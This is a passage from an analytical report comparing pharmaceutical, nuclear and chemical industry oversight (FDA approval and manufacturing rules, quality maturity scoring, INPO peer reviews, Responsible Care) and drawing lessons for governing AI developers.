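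Congress's 1962 amendments required "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies that a drug works. They also required the FDA to decide on each drug, rather than letting its silence count as approval, and made good manufacturing practice a legal duty. The amendments did not fit the thalidomide disaster very well, because thalidomide worked as a sedative and the 1938 Act already covered safety. Senator Estes Kefauver had been campaigning against high prices and useless drugs for years, and the scandal brought him enough votes to pass the amendments.

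### What trials show and what they miss

A company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals. With the FDA's permission, it then gives the drug to a small number of people, often healthy volunteers, to learn about doses and side effects. Trials in patients follow, and the largest usually assign hundreds or thousands of patients at random to either the new drug or a placebo or existing treatment. Because patients don't choose their group, randomisation removes the selection effect that biases studies of certified firms.

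A drug company designs and pays for the trials of its drug, while the FDA's reviewers examine the data and can inspect the trial sites. Companies also pay for part of the review through fees, which in 2008 covered about half of the $680 million the FDA was spending on reviews of new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

Even large trials miss rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the risk at one in 1,000. If two million people later take the drug, a risk of one in 1,000 would mean 2,000 cases. The FDA therefore approves medicines knowing that some harms may appear only after they go on sale.

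The medicines regulator requires companies to pass on reports of serious side effects, and doctors and patients can send in their own. It can then add a warning to the label or press for the drug's withdrawal. But many side effects are never reported, and the reports don't show how many people took the drug without trouble, so they are more useful for identifying a possible risk than for measuring it.

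A drug company that sells in many countries could once face different evidence requirements in each. In 1990, regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States set up what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes shared guidelines on trials, manufacturing and the monitoring of side effects. ICH does not carry out inspections or issue certificates. Experts from regulators and industry draft each guideline together. The regulators then consult the public in their own countries, adopt the final text and put it into effect at home.

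Three ICH guidelines are FDA guidance: Q9 on managing risks to quality, Q10 on quality systems and Q12 on changes during a product's life. According to GMP Publishing's *EU Parliament adopts position on EU pharmaceutical reform*, the ICH assembly adopted a new guideline in November 2026 on stability testing, which establishes how long a medicine keeps. ICH is a more promising model for AI than a purely private standards body, because the regulators who will enforce a guideline help to write it. But the companies that must follow the guideline also help to write it, and patients have no vote of their own.

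### Inside the factory

Testing the finished product is a poor way to find an occasional bad vial. If one vial in 1,000 is contaminated, a laboratory that opens 20 has a 98% chance of finding nothing, and the factory cannot sell the opened vials. Regulators therefore also control how the factory works, through rules called good manufacturing practice (GMP). These include rules on clean air, training, instrument calibration and batch records. Under American law, a medicine made in breach of these rules counts as adulterated even if every tablet is chemically perfect.

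FDA investigators compare a factory's written procedures with what its staff do, and its reported results with the raw laboratory data. A company cannot refuse them entry, as FDA's *CDER’s Quality Management Maturity (QMM) Program* (2023) explains. The agency then classifies the inspection as needing no action, voluntary action or official action. If it finds serious failures, it can block imports or refuse to approve products from that factory. In the European Union (EU), national authorities, rather than companies hired by the factory, issue GMP certificates. They enter the certificates in a shared database, which also has a section for reports of non-compliance, as EMA's *EudraGMP Homepage* shows.

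US regulations (21 CFR 211.22) require every manufacturer of finished medicines to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished batches. The unit also reviews production records, makes sure that any errors are investigated, and approves or rejects procedures that affect a drug's quality. A production manager cannot ship a batch that the unit has rejected, even to meet a deadline.

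The rule gives the unit's members authority, but it can't by itself make them willing to use it, because they are still employees with the same boss and the same interest in the company's survival as everyone else. They resemble Boeing's authorised representatives in this respect, though they don't act on the regulator's behalf.

In the EU, a named individual, the Qualified Person, must certify in a register that each batch was made and checked according to the law and the product's authorisation. This person normally has a degree in pharmacy, chemistry or a related science and at least two years of experience in medicine manufacturing. Authorities can suspend a Qualified Person who neglects this duty. Under EMA's *Guidance on good manufacturing practice and good distribution practice*, if a manufacturer combines several batches into a "super batch", each original batch must still undergo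 all the authorised tests, and a recall must cover the whole combination.

In November 2026 the European Parliament gave final approval to a reform of EU pharmaceutical law, which The Brussels Times summarises in *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs*. The new directive replaces the 2001 directive that contains these duties, according to ECA Academy's *EU Pharma Package*, but it keeps the role of Qualified Person. The conditions for qualifying are now in an annex and are not much easier to meet, according to ECA Academy's *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*.

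Nobody can easily measure how many patients are protected by these duties, because every lawful factory in a market has them, so there is no comparison group. But these duties show that a law can require a company to give someone a veto, and that inspectors can check whether that person used it.

An AI developer could appoint someone with a similar veto, but that person would have a harder job. Frontier models have no specification comparable to the one for a batch of tablets. Rejecting one batch rarely threatens a drug company, while a developer that refused to release a model could lose its position in the market. Brundage and colleagues also point out that AI can do harm inside the company that builds it, before any outside customer uses it, so a veto that applied only to public release could come too late.

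### Scoring the management

A factory can comply with all of these rules and still be badly run. In 2019 a federal task force reported that 62% of the drugs that went into shortage between 2013 and 2017 did so because of manufacturing or quality problems. The task force partly blamed the market. A hospital can compare the prices of two generic injections, but it can't tell which factory is more likely to halt production, so the better-run factory earns nothing extra for its reliability.

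The FDA runs Quality Management Maturity (QMM), a voluntary programme that scores how far a factory's management goes beyond the legal minimum. The agency had earlier proposed that manufacturers report quality metrics, such as the share of batches that fail. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Announces Third Year of Voluntary Quality Management Maturity Prototype Assessment Program* (2026) describes QMM as what that proposal became. The FDA stresses that QMM differs from the proposal in that its assessors ask why a factory chose its metrics and what it does with the results.

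Quality problems still contribute to drug shortages. Twum (2026), in *An Update on CDER's Quality Management Maturity Program*, attributes 42% of new shortages in 2022–2024 to quality problems or manufacturing delays and 32% to rising demand. These shares are approximate, because all his categories together add up to only 92%, a gap too large to be explained by rounding.

#### The first pilots

*Lessons from CDER's Quality Management Maturity Pilot Programs* (Maguire, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) describes how two FDA contractors tried different methods of assessing quality management between October 2020 and March 2022. One contractor assessed seven American factories that make finished medicines. Each factory rated itself on 24 questions, and the assessors then discussed the answers that needed clarifying. The other contractor assessed eight foreign factories that make active ingredients,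 using 66 questions and no self-rating. Participants estimated that an assessment took about 100 hours of their time.

The assessments had several problems. Complicated descriptions of the levels made the scores subjective. Some topics appeared under several headings, so a weakness could count more than once. Assessors asked leading questions, strayed from the script and missed chances to follow up. Because of the pandemic, they worked entirely by video and could not interview staff independently on site. The contractors used different methods, so nobody could properly compare the two groups.

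Participants mostly liked the assessments, and many said they revealed weaknesses that inspections and their own audits had missed. At an FDA workshop in 2022, 99% of more than 400 people polled thought that buyers should consider a factory's maturity. People who attend a workshop on quality management are likely to approve of it, so the poll probably overstates wider support. An FDA advisory committee voted 9–0 for the programme in November 2022.

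#### What the assessors look for

The FDA then settled on five practice areas. The table condenses its descriptions of factories at the two ends of the scale.

| Practice area | Less mature factory | More mature factory |
|---|---|---|
| Management commitment to quality | Quality goals are vague or unknown to staff, and improvements get no money | Quality goals are part of the business plan and have a budget |
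| Business continuity | Few plans for a disrupted supply | Backup suppliers, demand forecasts and sensible stocks |
| Advanced quality system | Fixes failures after they happen | Reviews risks regularly and prevents failures |
| Technical excellence | Scattered data and resistance to new methods | Combines data to spot hazards and adopts proven technology |
| Employee engagement and empowerment | Seldom asks staff for suggestions | Staff raise problems without fear of reprisal |

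A rubric describes five levels for each question. One question is about how the factory uses risk management in its decisions. A factory scores 1 if it ignores risk, 2 if it considers risk inconsistently, 3 if it considers risk systematically in commercial manufacturing, 4 if it does so at every stage of a product's life, and 5 if it has "optimized" the practice. Assessors give full credit only if the factory can substantiate its answer.

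This is fairly concrete, and an assessor could ask an AI developer much the same thing. But the levels measure how widely and consistently people consider risk, not whether they judge it correctly. A high score on this question would not have exposed Boeing's wrong assumption about how pilots would react to MCAS.

#### The 2024 results

In 2024 the FDA tried the new method on nine establishments, including makers of generic and branded drugs and a contract testing laboratory. Each assessment took five days. Four were done on site, four partly on site and one remotely. Teams of three scored the establishments and resolved their disagreements. Twum gives the scores, out of 5, from which the averages are calculated.

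| Establishment | Management commitment | Business continuity | Quality system | Technical excellence | Employee engagement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| B | 4.8 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| C | 4.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| D | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| E | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| F | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
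| G | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| H | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| I | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

Eglovitch (2026), in *QMM*, reports that participants did well on management commitment and employee engagement and worse on the technical areas. Average scores for the different areas were within half a point of each other, while averages for the establishments ranged from 2.4 to 4.6. All nine establishments volunteered and needed an acceptable inspection record to take part, so if the scores are a valid measure, factories that satisfy inspectors can still differ greatly in how well they are managed.

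Establishments that scored well in one area also tended to score well in the others. In eight of the nine, the highest and lowest area scores are less than a point apart. This may be because good management improves all five areas. But the same three people scored all five areas in the same week, so a good early impression of the managers could have raised the later score for data handling. Having a different team score each area would help to distinguish these explanations.

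The detailed scores are more useful. Establishment D scored 4.6 for management's responsibility for quality but only 3.6 for management's communication, so its leaders apparently took quality seriously but did not communicate this well. Quality risk management averaged only 3.3, the lowest of the detailed scores that Twum lists for the weakest areas. The FDA concluded that the method could distinguish between establishments, but that some rubrics needed simplifying because assessors scored them inconsistently.

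#### Still a prototype

A second group went through the process between September 2025 and April 2026. In February 2026 the FDA invited up to nine volunteers for a third group, in a notice in the Federal Register (2026). Each participant gets a report with its scores and, for each area, two or three strengths and two or three possible improvements. The FDA encourages participants to work on at least one of the improvements and arranges meetings roughly three and six months after the assessment. In late 2026 the FDA's programme page, *CDER Quality Management Maturity*, still described the method as a prototype.

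Under the notice, FDA staff other than factory inspectors do the assessments. (Eglovitch writes that independent third parties did the work in 2024.) The agency promises not to use the assessors' findings to enforce GMP. People are more likely to admit problems to someone who can't punish them for it. But a factory that scores 2.4 faces no consequence. The FDA has not named the establishments in its published results, so hospitals still can't see which factories are well run, and the market failure that inspired the programme remains.

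The FDA has considered rewarding participation in its quality management maturity program with fewer inspections, according to Pink Sheet's *What Carrots Will US FDA Offer For Quality Management Maturity Participation?*. That would make participation more attractive, but it would also give factories a reason to prepare for the rubric instead of improving. Citeline's *Quality Management Maturity Scheme Questioned As US FDA Seeks Testers* reports that industry groups questioned the program's direction and pointed to newer ways of predicting quality and reliability.

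The FDA has not yet shown that a high score predicts fewer shortages or defects. Maguire and colleagues cite research in which factories with mature practices delivered more reliably, but the findings were correlations and the research did not test this rubric. With nine establishments, the correlation between scores and later performance would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant, and with 27 it would have to exceed 0.38. The FDA also changed the rubric after the first group, which makes pooling the groups harder. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so anyone grading their governance will have even less data.

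### Do inspections find the bad factories?

Researchers know more about ordinary inspections. The best study, *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017), covers medical device factories, which the FDA also inspects. It followed inspections and recalls over seven years, with 4,767 inspection results and 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants, according to DOTmed (2017). It used a Cox model, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the rate of recalls.

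Inspection results reliably predicted later recalls, but inspections became less informative as investigators got to know a plant. Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?* reports that the recall rate was 21% higher when the same investigator inspected a plant for a second time and 57% higher after a third inspection.

The figure for third visits is less certain, because few investigators returned that often. The appendix to Ball and colleagues' study lists 1,285 second visits but only 285 third or later ones. The direction of cause is also uncertain. Investigators who know a plant may overlook its faults, but the FDA may also send the same person back to plants that already have problems.

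The researchers projected that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%. But their data averaged 409 recalls a year, so 20% would be closer to 80. Nobody had tested the policy either. Rotation would still be a cheap precaution for the FDA. It would be harder in AI, where Brundage and colleagues list the need for more competent auditors among the most urgent challenges.

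The study suggests that investigators can tell good plants from bad ones, but not that their visits improve the bad ones. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of quality because managers often have some discretion over them, so a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on the market.

*Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?* (Noh, Gray and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,443 generic drugs sold in the United States but made in different countries. It found 54% more reports of serious harm, such as hospitalisation, disability or death, for drugs made in India than for American-made ones, according to ScienceAlert. The researchers had to overcome a serious lack of information about where each drug was made. Ball (2025), one of the co-authors, told the Senate that this lack of information is why the question had gone unstudied.

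Older generics accounted for the result, according to the Kelley School of Business, where Ball works. Price competition may explain this, since a factory that earns very little on each tablet has a strong reason to cut costs. Another possible explanation is that the FDA arranges its foreign inspections in advance. The researchers think advance notice may let manufacturers hide problems and that unannounced visits could make a big difference, according to Technology Networks' *Generic Drugs Produced in India Linked to More Severe Adverse Events*.

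The study could not isolate the effect of inspections, because Indian and American factories also differ in costs and suppliers, among other things. ThePrint's *Top pharma alliance refutes ‘ill-researched’ US study* describes an Indian industry group's objection that reports of side effects do not prove that a drug caused them. That is true, but it also applies to American-made drugs, so it doesn't explain a gap between equivalent products. Patients who take cheaper versions may also differ from other patients in ways the data don't record. The result is still a good reason to make inspections abroad unannounced and see whether the gap narrows.

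### The cost of waiting and the cost of hurrying

Strict approval can also harm patients by keeping useful drugs from them. The economist Sam Peltzman began the modern debate in 1973 with *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. After the 1962 amendments, the number of new drugs introduced in the United States each year fell by more than half. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between market size and the number of new drugs to estimate how many would have appeared without the amendments, and he attributed most of the fall to them.

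He then looked for the benefit. He reasoned that if many drugs before 1962 had been useless, doctors would have learned this and stopped prescribing them, and their sales would have dropped. He found little sign of that and concluded that consumers had lost more from going without new drugs than they had gained from avoiding useless ones. In the same year William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain and found that many new medicines had reached British patients first, a delay that became known as the drug lag.

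Critics, including Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins in 1975, questioned how Peltzman had measured the benefits. His test works only if doctors can tell from experience whether a drug helps. Often they can't, because many patients recover anyway, which is why controlled trials exist. An official review of medicines that the FDA had allowed between 1938 and 1962 judged hundreds of them ineffective, which also suggests that sales were a poor guide to whether a drug worked.

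Another objection was that the fall might have had other causes, such as a shortage of promising ideas. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared research productivity in the United States and Britain, in effect a difference-in-differences study. Productivity fell in both countries, but much more in the United States. Peltzman had probably blamed the law for too much of the decline, but the law does seem to have caused some of it. The loss to patients depends on which drugs never arrived, and a simple count gives a cure and a slightly different sedative equal weight.

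Regulators also have more to fear from a bad approval than from a delay, because reporters can find patients harmed by an approved drug but can seldom find those who would have lived if another drug had arrived sooner. Partly to counter this caution, Congress passed a law in 1992 that let the FDA collect fees from companies in return for meeting review deadlines. The deadlines are not binding, but Congress considers how well the FDA has met them when renewing the fees.

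Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) investigated whether the deadlines led to hasty decisions. They studied when the FDA approved entirely new drugs between 1950 and 2004 and whether the timing changed after the 1992 law, as Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes. They then checked which drugs later had safety problems: a withdrawal, a "black box" warning (the most serious kind on an American label) or the removal of a form of the drug from sale.

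Of the 313 drugs approved between 1993 and 2004, 97 were approved within two months of the deadline. About 14% of these later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of the other 216, according to KFF Health News. One of the 97 was the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

These percentages amount to about 14 drugs in one group and seven in the other, so a few changes could alter the result considerably. If three of the 14 belonged in the other group, the rates would be 12% and 5%. The FDA disputed the findings, and its drug chief, Janet Woodcock, said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* reports that the researchers rechecked their statistics and stood by them.

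A selection effect is harder to rule out. Reviewers probably finish the easy cases early, so drugs with doubtful safety would tend to be approved near the deadline even if nobody hurried. But the comparison group also included drugs approved well after their deadlines, which should have been the hardest cases. The study is therefore reasonable but not conclusive evidence that deadlines cause mistakes. An AI certifier would face more of this pressure if developers announced their launch dates before it finished its work.

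## Standards bodies run by the nuclear and chemical industries

The FAA and the FDA are government agencies, but American nuclear operators and chemical manufacturers each set up their own standards body after disasters damaged the reputation of every company in their industry. Both bodies are self-regulatory organisations, which set rules for their members and get their funding from the industry. Many people who study regulation admire the nuclear body, but members of the chemical body polluted more than similar companies outside it. The reasons for this difference are relevant to the standards authority that AI companies are planning, and to proposals to model it on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers.

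### Inside a nuclear peer review

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut the flow of cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier a valve of the same kind had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The crew there noticed in time, but nobody made sure that other plants learned from the incident. A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards, and in December 1979 the utilities opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. Every company that ran an American nuclear power plant joined.

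For most of its history, INPO has sent a team to each plant about every two years. About 20 people, including staff on loan from other utilities, visit for around two weeks. They watch crews in the control room and in simulator exercises, follow maintenance jobs, and interview everyone from technicians to executives. Much of this work concerns what the industry calls safety culture, such as whether staff report their own mistakes, question odd readings and expect managers to act on bad news. Many of the reviewers have run reactors themselves, so they are more likely than a general auditor to notice when a crew is reciting a shift handover rather than doing it carefully.

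If the reviewers find a large enough gap, they document it and its causes in an "area for improvement", and INPO then works with the plant to close it. Gallier (2026) interviewed the executive in charge of this work in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*. INPO now also monitors plants continuously and sorts them into four categories by how much attention they need. Just under 70% are in the category that needs the least attention, and INPO wants 90% there by 2030.

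INPO has traditionally rated each plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but shares them with the utilities' chief executives, who care most about one another's opinion. At an annual conference, INPO's president would present the results plant by plant to all the chief executives together, so the head of the worst performer had to be there while his peers saw his score. Joseph Rees, in his 1994 book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, called the success of the industry's self-regulation surprising and treated this peer pressure as central to it.

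A bad rating also costs money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, requires the plants it covers to belong to INPO and considers their ratings when it sets premiums. The other utilities have a direct stake in how a weak plant performs because they share the insurer's losses.

The utilities pay for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and their chief executives sit on its board. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, calls it unusual that the industry oversees INPO while giving it "ample authority to bring pressure for change" on individual members. The NRC licenses plants, keeps inspectors at each site and can order a reactor to shut down, none of which INPO can do. INPO aims for performance above the legal minimum and looks at matters the NRC usually leaves alone,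 such as how well a utility's head office runs its plants.

The one formal link between the NRC and INPO is staff training. The NRC requires plants to train their staff properly and relies on INPO to certify the training programmes, which the industry calls accreditation. According to Gallier, five members of a larger board, three of them from outside the utilities, decide each renewal, and the NRC checks the process every year.

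### The operators who fell asleep

The Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania was a test of whether the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could discipline a member that did not act on its criticism. INPO's reviewers had criticised the plant's management for several years in the 1980s, but the operator, Philadelphia Electric, changed little. On 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the company to shut down the plant's two working reactors after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty.

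In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent Philadelphia Electric a scathing letter about its recovery plan. He wrote that the company had not changed its approach to managing nuclear plants and that its corporate culture needed to change. Within a few months the company's president had resigned and its chairman had retired early. The NRC fined the company $1.25 million and did not allow a restart until 1989.

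INPO clearly failed to discipline this member on its own, since years of private criticism had not stopped the operators from sleeping on duty. After the shutdown, similar criticism was part of the reason two executives lost their jobs. But by then the company was also paying for replacement electricity and needed the NRC's consent to reopen the plant, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed.

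The plant's three other owners had also lost money, and all three sued Philadelphia Electric. In a 1989 opinion, Chief Judge Gerry noted that the companies had long cooperated and that the NRC's suspension had contributed to the dispute. The owners, like the executives, faced serious consequences only after the government had acted.

INPO can also share its findings with the regulator, the NRC. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) reports that INPO had twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

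### Safer plants, with many possible causes

American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO began. They produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and have produced more than 90% in recent years. Unplanned automatic shutdowns have fallen from several per reactor per year to fewer than one. In 2020, INPO set a goal of halving "consequential events", its term for precursors to more serious events, over ten years. An INPO executive told Gallier that the industry had beaten the annual target every year.

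These trends can't show what INPO contributed. Every plant belonged to it almost from the start, so there are no non-members to compare, and the NRC also rewrote its rules and stepped up inspections after Three Mile Island. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report by the industry's lobby group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, attributes 20 years of improvement to the utilities' safety culture, a strong regulator, INPO, and the NRC's decision to concentrate on the largest risks, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

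From the late 1990s, about half of the reactors also passed from regulated utilities to companies that sold power in competitive markets. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated that this change and the accompanying mergers raised output by around 10%.

Much of the public information about INPO also comes from INPO. NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, which the government prepared for an international review and published in May 2026, includes a section by INPO on how the industry maintains safety.

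Peer review can also miss serious faults. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant with the earlier valve failure, found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining still held the pressure. The corrosion had been growing for years, and neither INPO's reviewers nor the NRC's inspectors had caught it.

### A code without a check

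In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public blamed the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%, and the industry's own polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another.

The Canadian chemical industry started a programme called Responsible Care. The American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted it at the end of the 1980s and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, process safety and emergency planning. By 2000, chemical industries in 45 countries had versions of the programme, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

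King and Lenox point out that the codes set standards for inputs but not results. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify an amount. A company could comply by redesigning a chemical process or by using less paper in its offices.

Companies assessed their own progress once a year, and their chief executives signed the forms. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but never did, partly because competition law limits how far rivals can punish one another. A board member described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

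In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 plants in the chemical industry's self-regulation programme and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded and that 17% of those, about 19 plants, answered every question. Members began voluntary peer reviews in 1996, but these confirmed only that a company had suitable systems. When the group repeated its test in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the required information.

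### Did members pollute less?

Researchers could check Responsible Care against emissions because American law requires factories to report releases of listed toxic chemicals, and the government publishes the reports in the Toxics Release Inventory. King and Lenox used the reports of 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most toxic ones counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit, and they classed any plant that emitted more as dirty for its type.

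The programme's first members were larger, better known and more polluting for their type of business than non-members. Part of the reason is that well-known companies lose more when the public turns against the industry. Heavy polluters also gain more from the cover that membership provides. Because of this selection effect, a simple comparison of members with non-members would make the programme look worse than it was.

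King and Lenox therefore compared rates of improvement. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but members' emissions, measured relative to others of their type, improved more slowly than non-members'. Non-members also improved faster after 1990 than before, while members' rate of improvement stayed about the same.

When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That method relies on the few companies that joined or left during the study, so it could easily miss a real effect. King and Lenox concluded that there was no evidence of a benefit and that it was too early to claim harm.

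Their data also had a weakness, because they estimated a plant's size in earlier years partly from a production ratio that the plant itself reported. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger warned in a working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, that a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter this ratio as 0.8, 8 or 80.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), the published version of that work, covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and deals with selection more directly. It uses instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a company joins but should not otherwise affect pollution at the plant under study. For example, if strict local rules force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less. If Dow joins, all its plants become members, including one in Louisiana where the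 rules have not changed. If pollution at the Louisiana plant then changes, membership is a plausible cause.

By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent non-member plants. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across the sample, so the increase equalled nearly four years of that decline.

The estimate fails if a company's operations in New Jersey affected its pollution in Louisiana in some other way. The programme would look better than it was if Dow applied in Louisiana what it had learned in New Jersey, and worse if Dow moved its dirtiest production south to escape the stricter rules. The size of the result also depends on the method, since the working paper found no average change in most versions of its analysis and an increase of 7–9% in several. Early Responsible Care probably did not reduce its members' pollution, but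 whether it increased pollution is less certain.

However, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* found that membership of the programme made accidents less likely between 1988 and 2001. It counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, and estimated that members avoided between 0.7 and 3 of these per 100 plants each year, depending on the method. Li and colleagues found no significant benefit in 1995–2010, perhaps because other companies had caught up or because only the early members had gained much.

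### What certification added

In 2002 the association answered criticism from Lenox by pointing to a new management system and outside verification of a new security programme (quoted in Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 every member also had to have independent, accredited auditors certify its management system, and had to renew the certificate every three years (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, 2013). Auditors visited both headquarters and plants, and all members had to finish the first round by the end of 2007.

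King later took some pride in this reform. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, cites a government report that credited King and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

The results did not support this. The final version of the certification study (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 member and non-member plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used difference-in-differences on 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents.

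Both studies could have missed a modest benefit. The association announced certification three years before it began, so some members may have improved before the period in which the studies measured its effect. In the 2013 draft of the emissions study, every member also counts as certified from 2005, although some did not finish their audits until 2007. Both problems push the estimated effect towards zero.

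Auditors may also have had little left to enforce, because government rules covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. The certificate covered only the management system, so a company could keep it while polluting as much as before.

### Sanctions, shared exposure and the regulator

King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation needs explicit sanctions from informed outsiders. They draw on Rees, who credited INPO's success partly to the NRC, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Peach Bottom fits this explanation, because the company's leaders kept their jobs until the NRC stepped in. Responsible Care partly fits it too. Certification added outside checks but no penalty tied to emissions, and it did not reduce them.

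But the Environmental Protection Agency and the workplace safety agency could also fine chemical companies throughout this period. Neither regulator used the industry's own assessments, as the NRC has done with INPO's, and the threat of a fine is of little use if nobody tells the regulator where to look.

Companies in both industries could be harmed by another company's accident, so this shared exposure explains less of the difference between the industries than people tend to assume. The exposure was greater in the nuclear industry, however. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, Germany permanently closed eight of its own reactors within months, whereas the Bhopal accident led to no comparable share of the world's chemical plants closing. According to the NRC, the utilities recognized that the actions of any one of them affect all the others. A chemical company could also protect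 its reputation through advertising, and King and Lenox argue that a trade association can work on public perception instead of the problem itself.

Several other differences between the industries would have helped INPO. By the NRC's count, it has 27 members, all running broadly similar plants that are easy to rank. The chemical association had about 180 members making thousands of different products, and most companies in the industry did not belong to it. In INPO's early years, most of its members were regional monopolies, which did not compete for customers and could often pass the cost of safety on to them.

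Low competition may have helped the utilities to build INPO, but it may not be necessary to keep it working. The economist Catherine Hausman found no general decline in safety when half the reactors moved into competitive markets. New reactor companies will again test whether INPO can work with competing firms. It is negotiating confidentiality agreements with some of these companies, which want to protect their designs, and has had little contact with some makers of very small reactors.

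A simpler explanation is that companies follow advice that saves them money. An unplanned shutdown can cost a nuclear operator more than a million dollars a day, so much of what INPO recommends for safety also protects revenue. Responsible Care offers a rough test, since its members had the same association, codes and weak sanctions for both accidents and pollution. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. The programme seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two results come from different statistical models and different agencies regulated the two hazards, but it does imply that self-regulation is weakest where a company can profit from harming outsiders, and that sanctions matter most there.

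This comparison covers only two industries, which differ in at least half a dozen ways, so nobody can say which difference was decisive. The strength of regulation can also change. In September 2025 the NRC's staff presented revisions to its basic inspection programme, following a law and an executive order, according to the NRC's *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting* (2025). INPO's executive told Gallier that INPO's work with the NRC had not changed. If the revisions weaken inspections, they will show how much INPO can do without the backing of a strong regulator.

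### Who gets to see the ratings

INPO's defenders say that secrecy makes its reviews honest. In their view, a plant manager who expects the findings to appear in the press will rehearse staff and dispute the wording, and a reviewer who might have to testify in a lawsuit will write less. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled against a campaign group that wanted the NRC to release INPO's reports on events at plants. The court held that the government could keep such material confidential if a company had supplied it voluntarily and would not normally publish it, partly because companies might otherwise stop supplying it.

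This secrecy was bad for the people who lived near Peach Bottom, who didn't know the plant had poor managers even though INPO had known for years. Confidential ratings also protect INPO from scrutiny, since outsiders can't check whether plants with good scores have fewer accidents or whether reviewers go easy on the companies that pay them.

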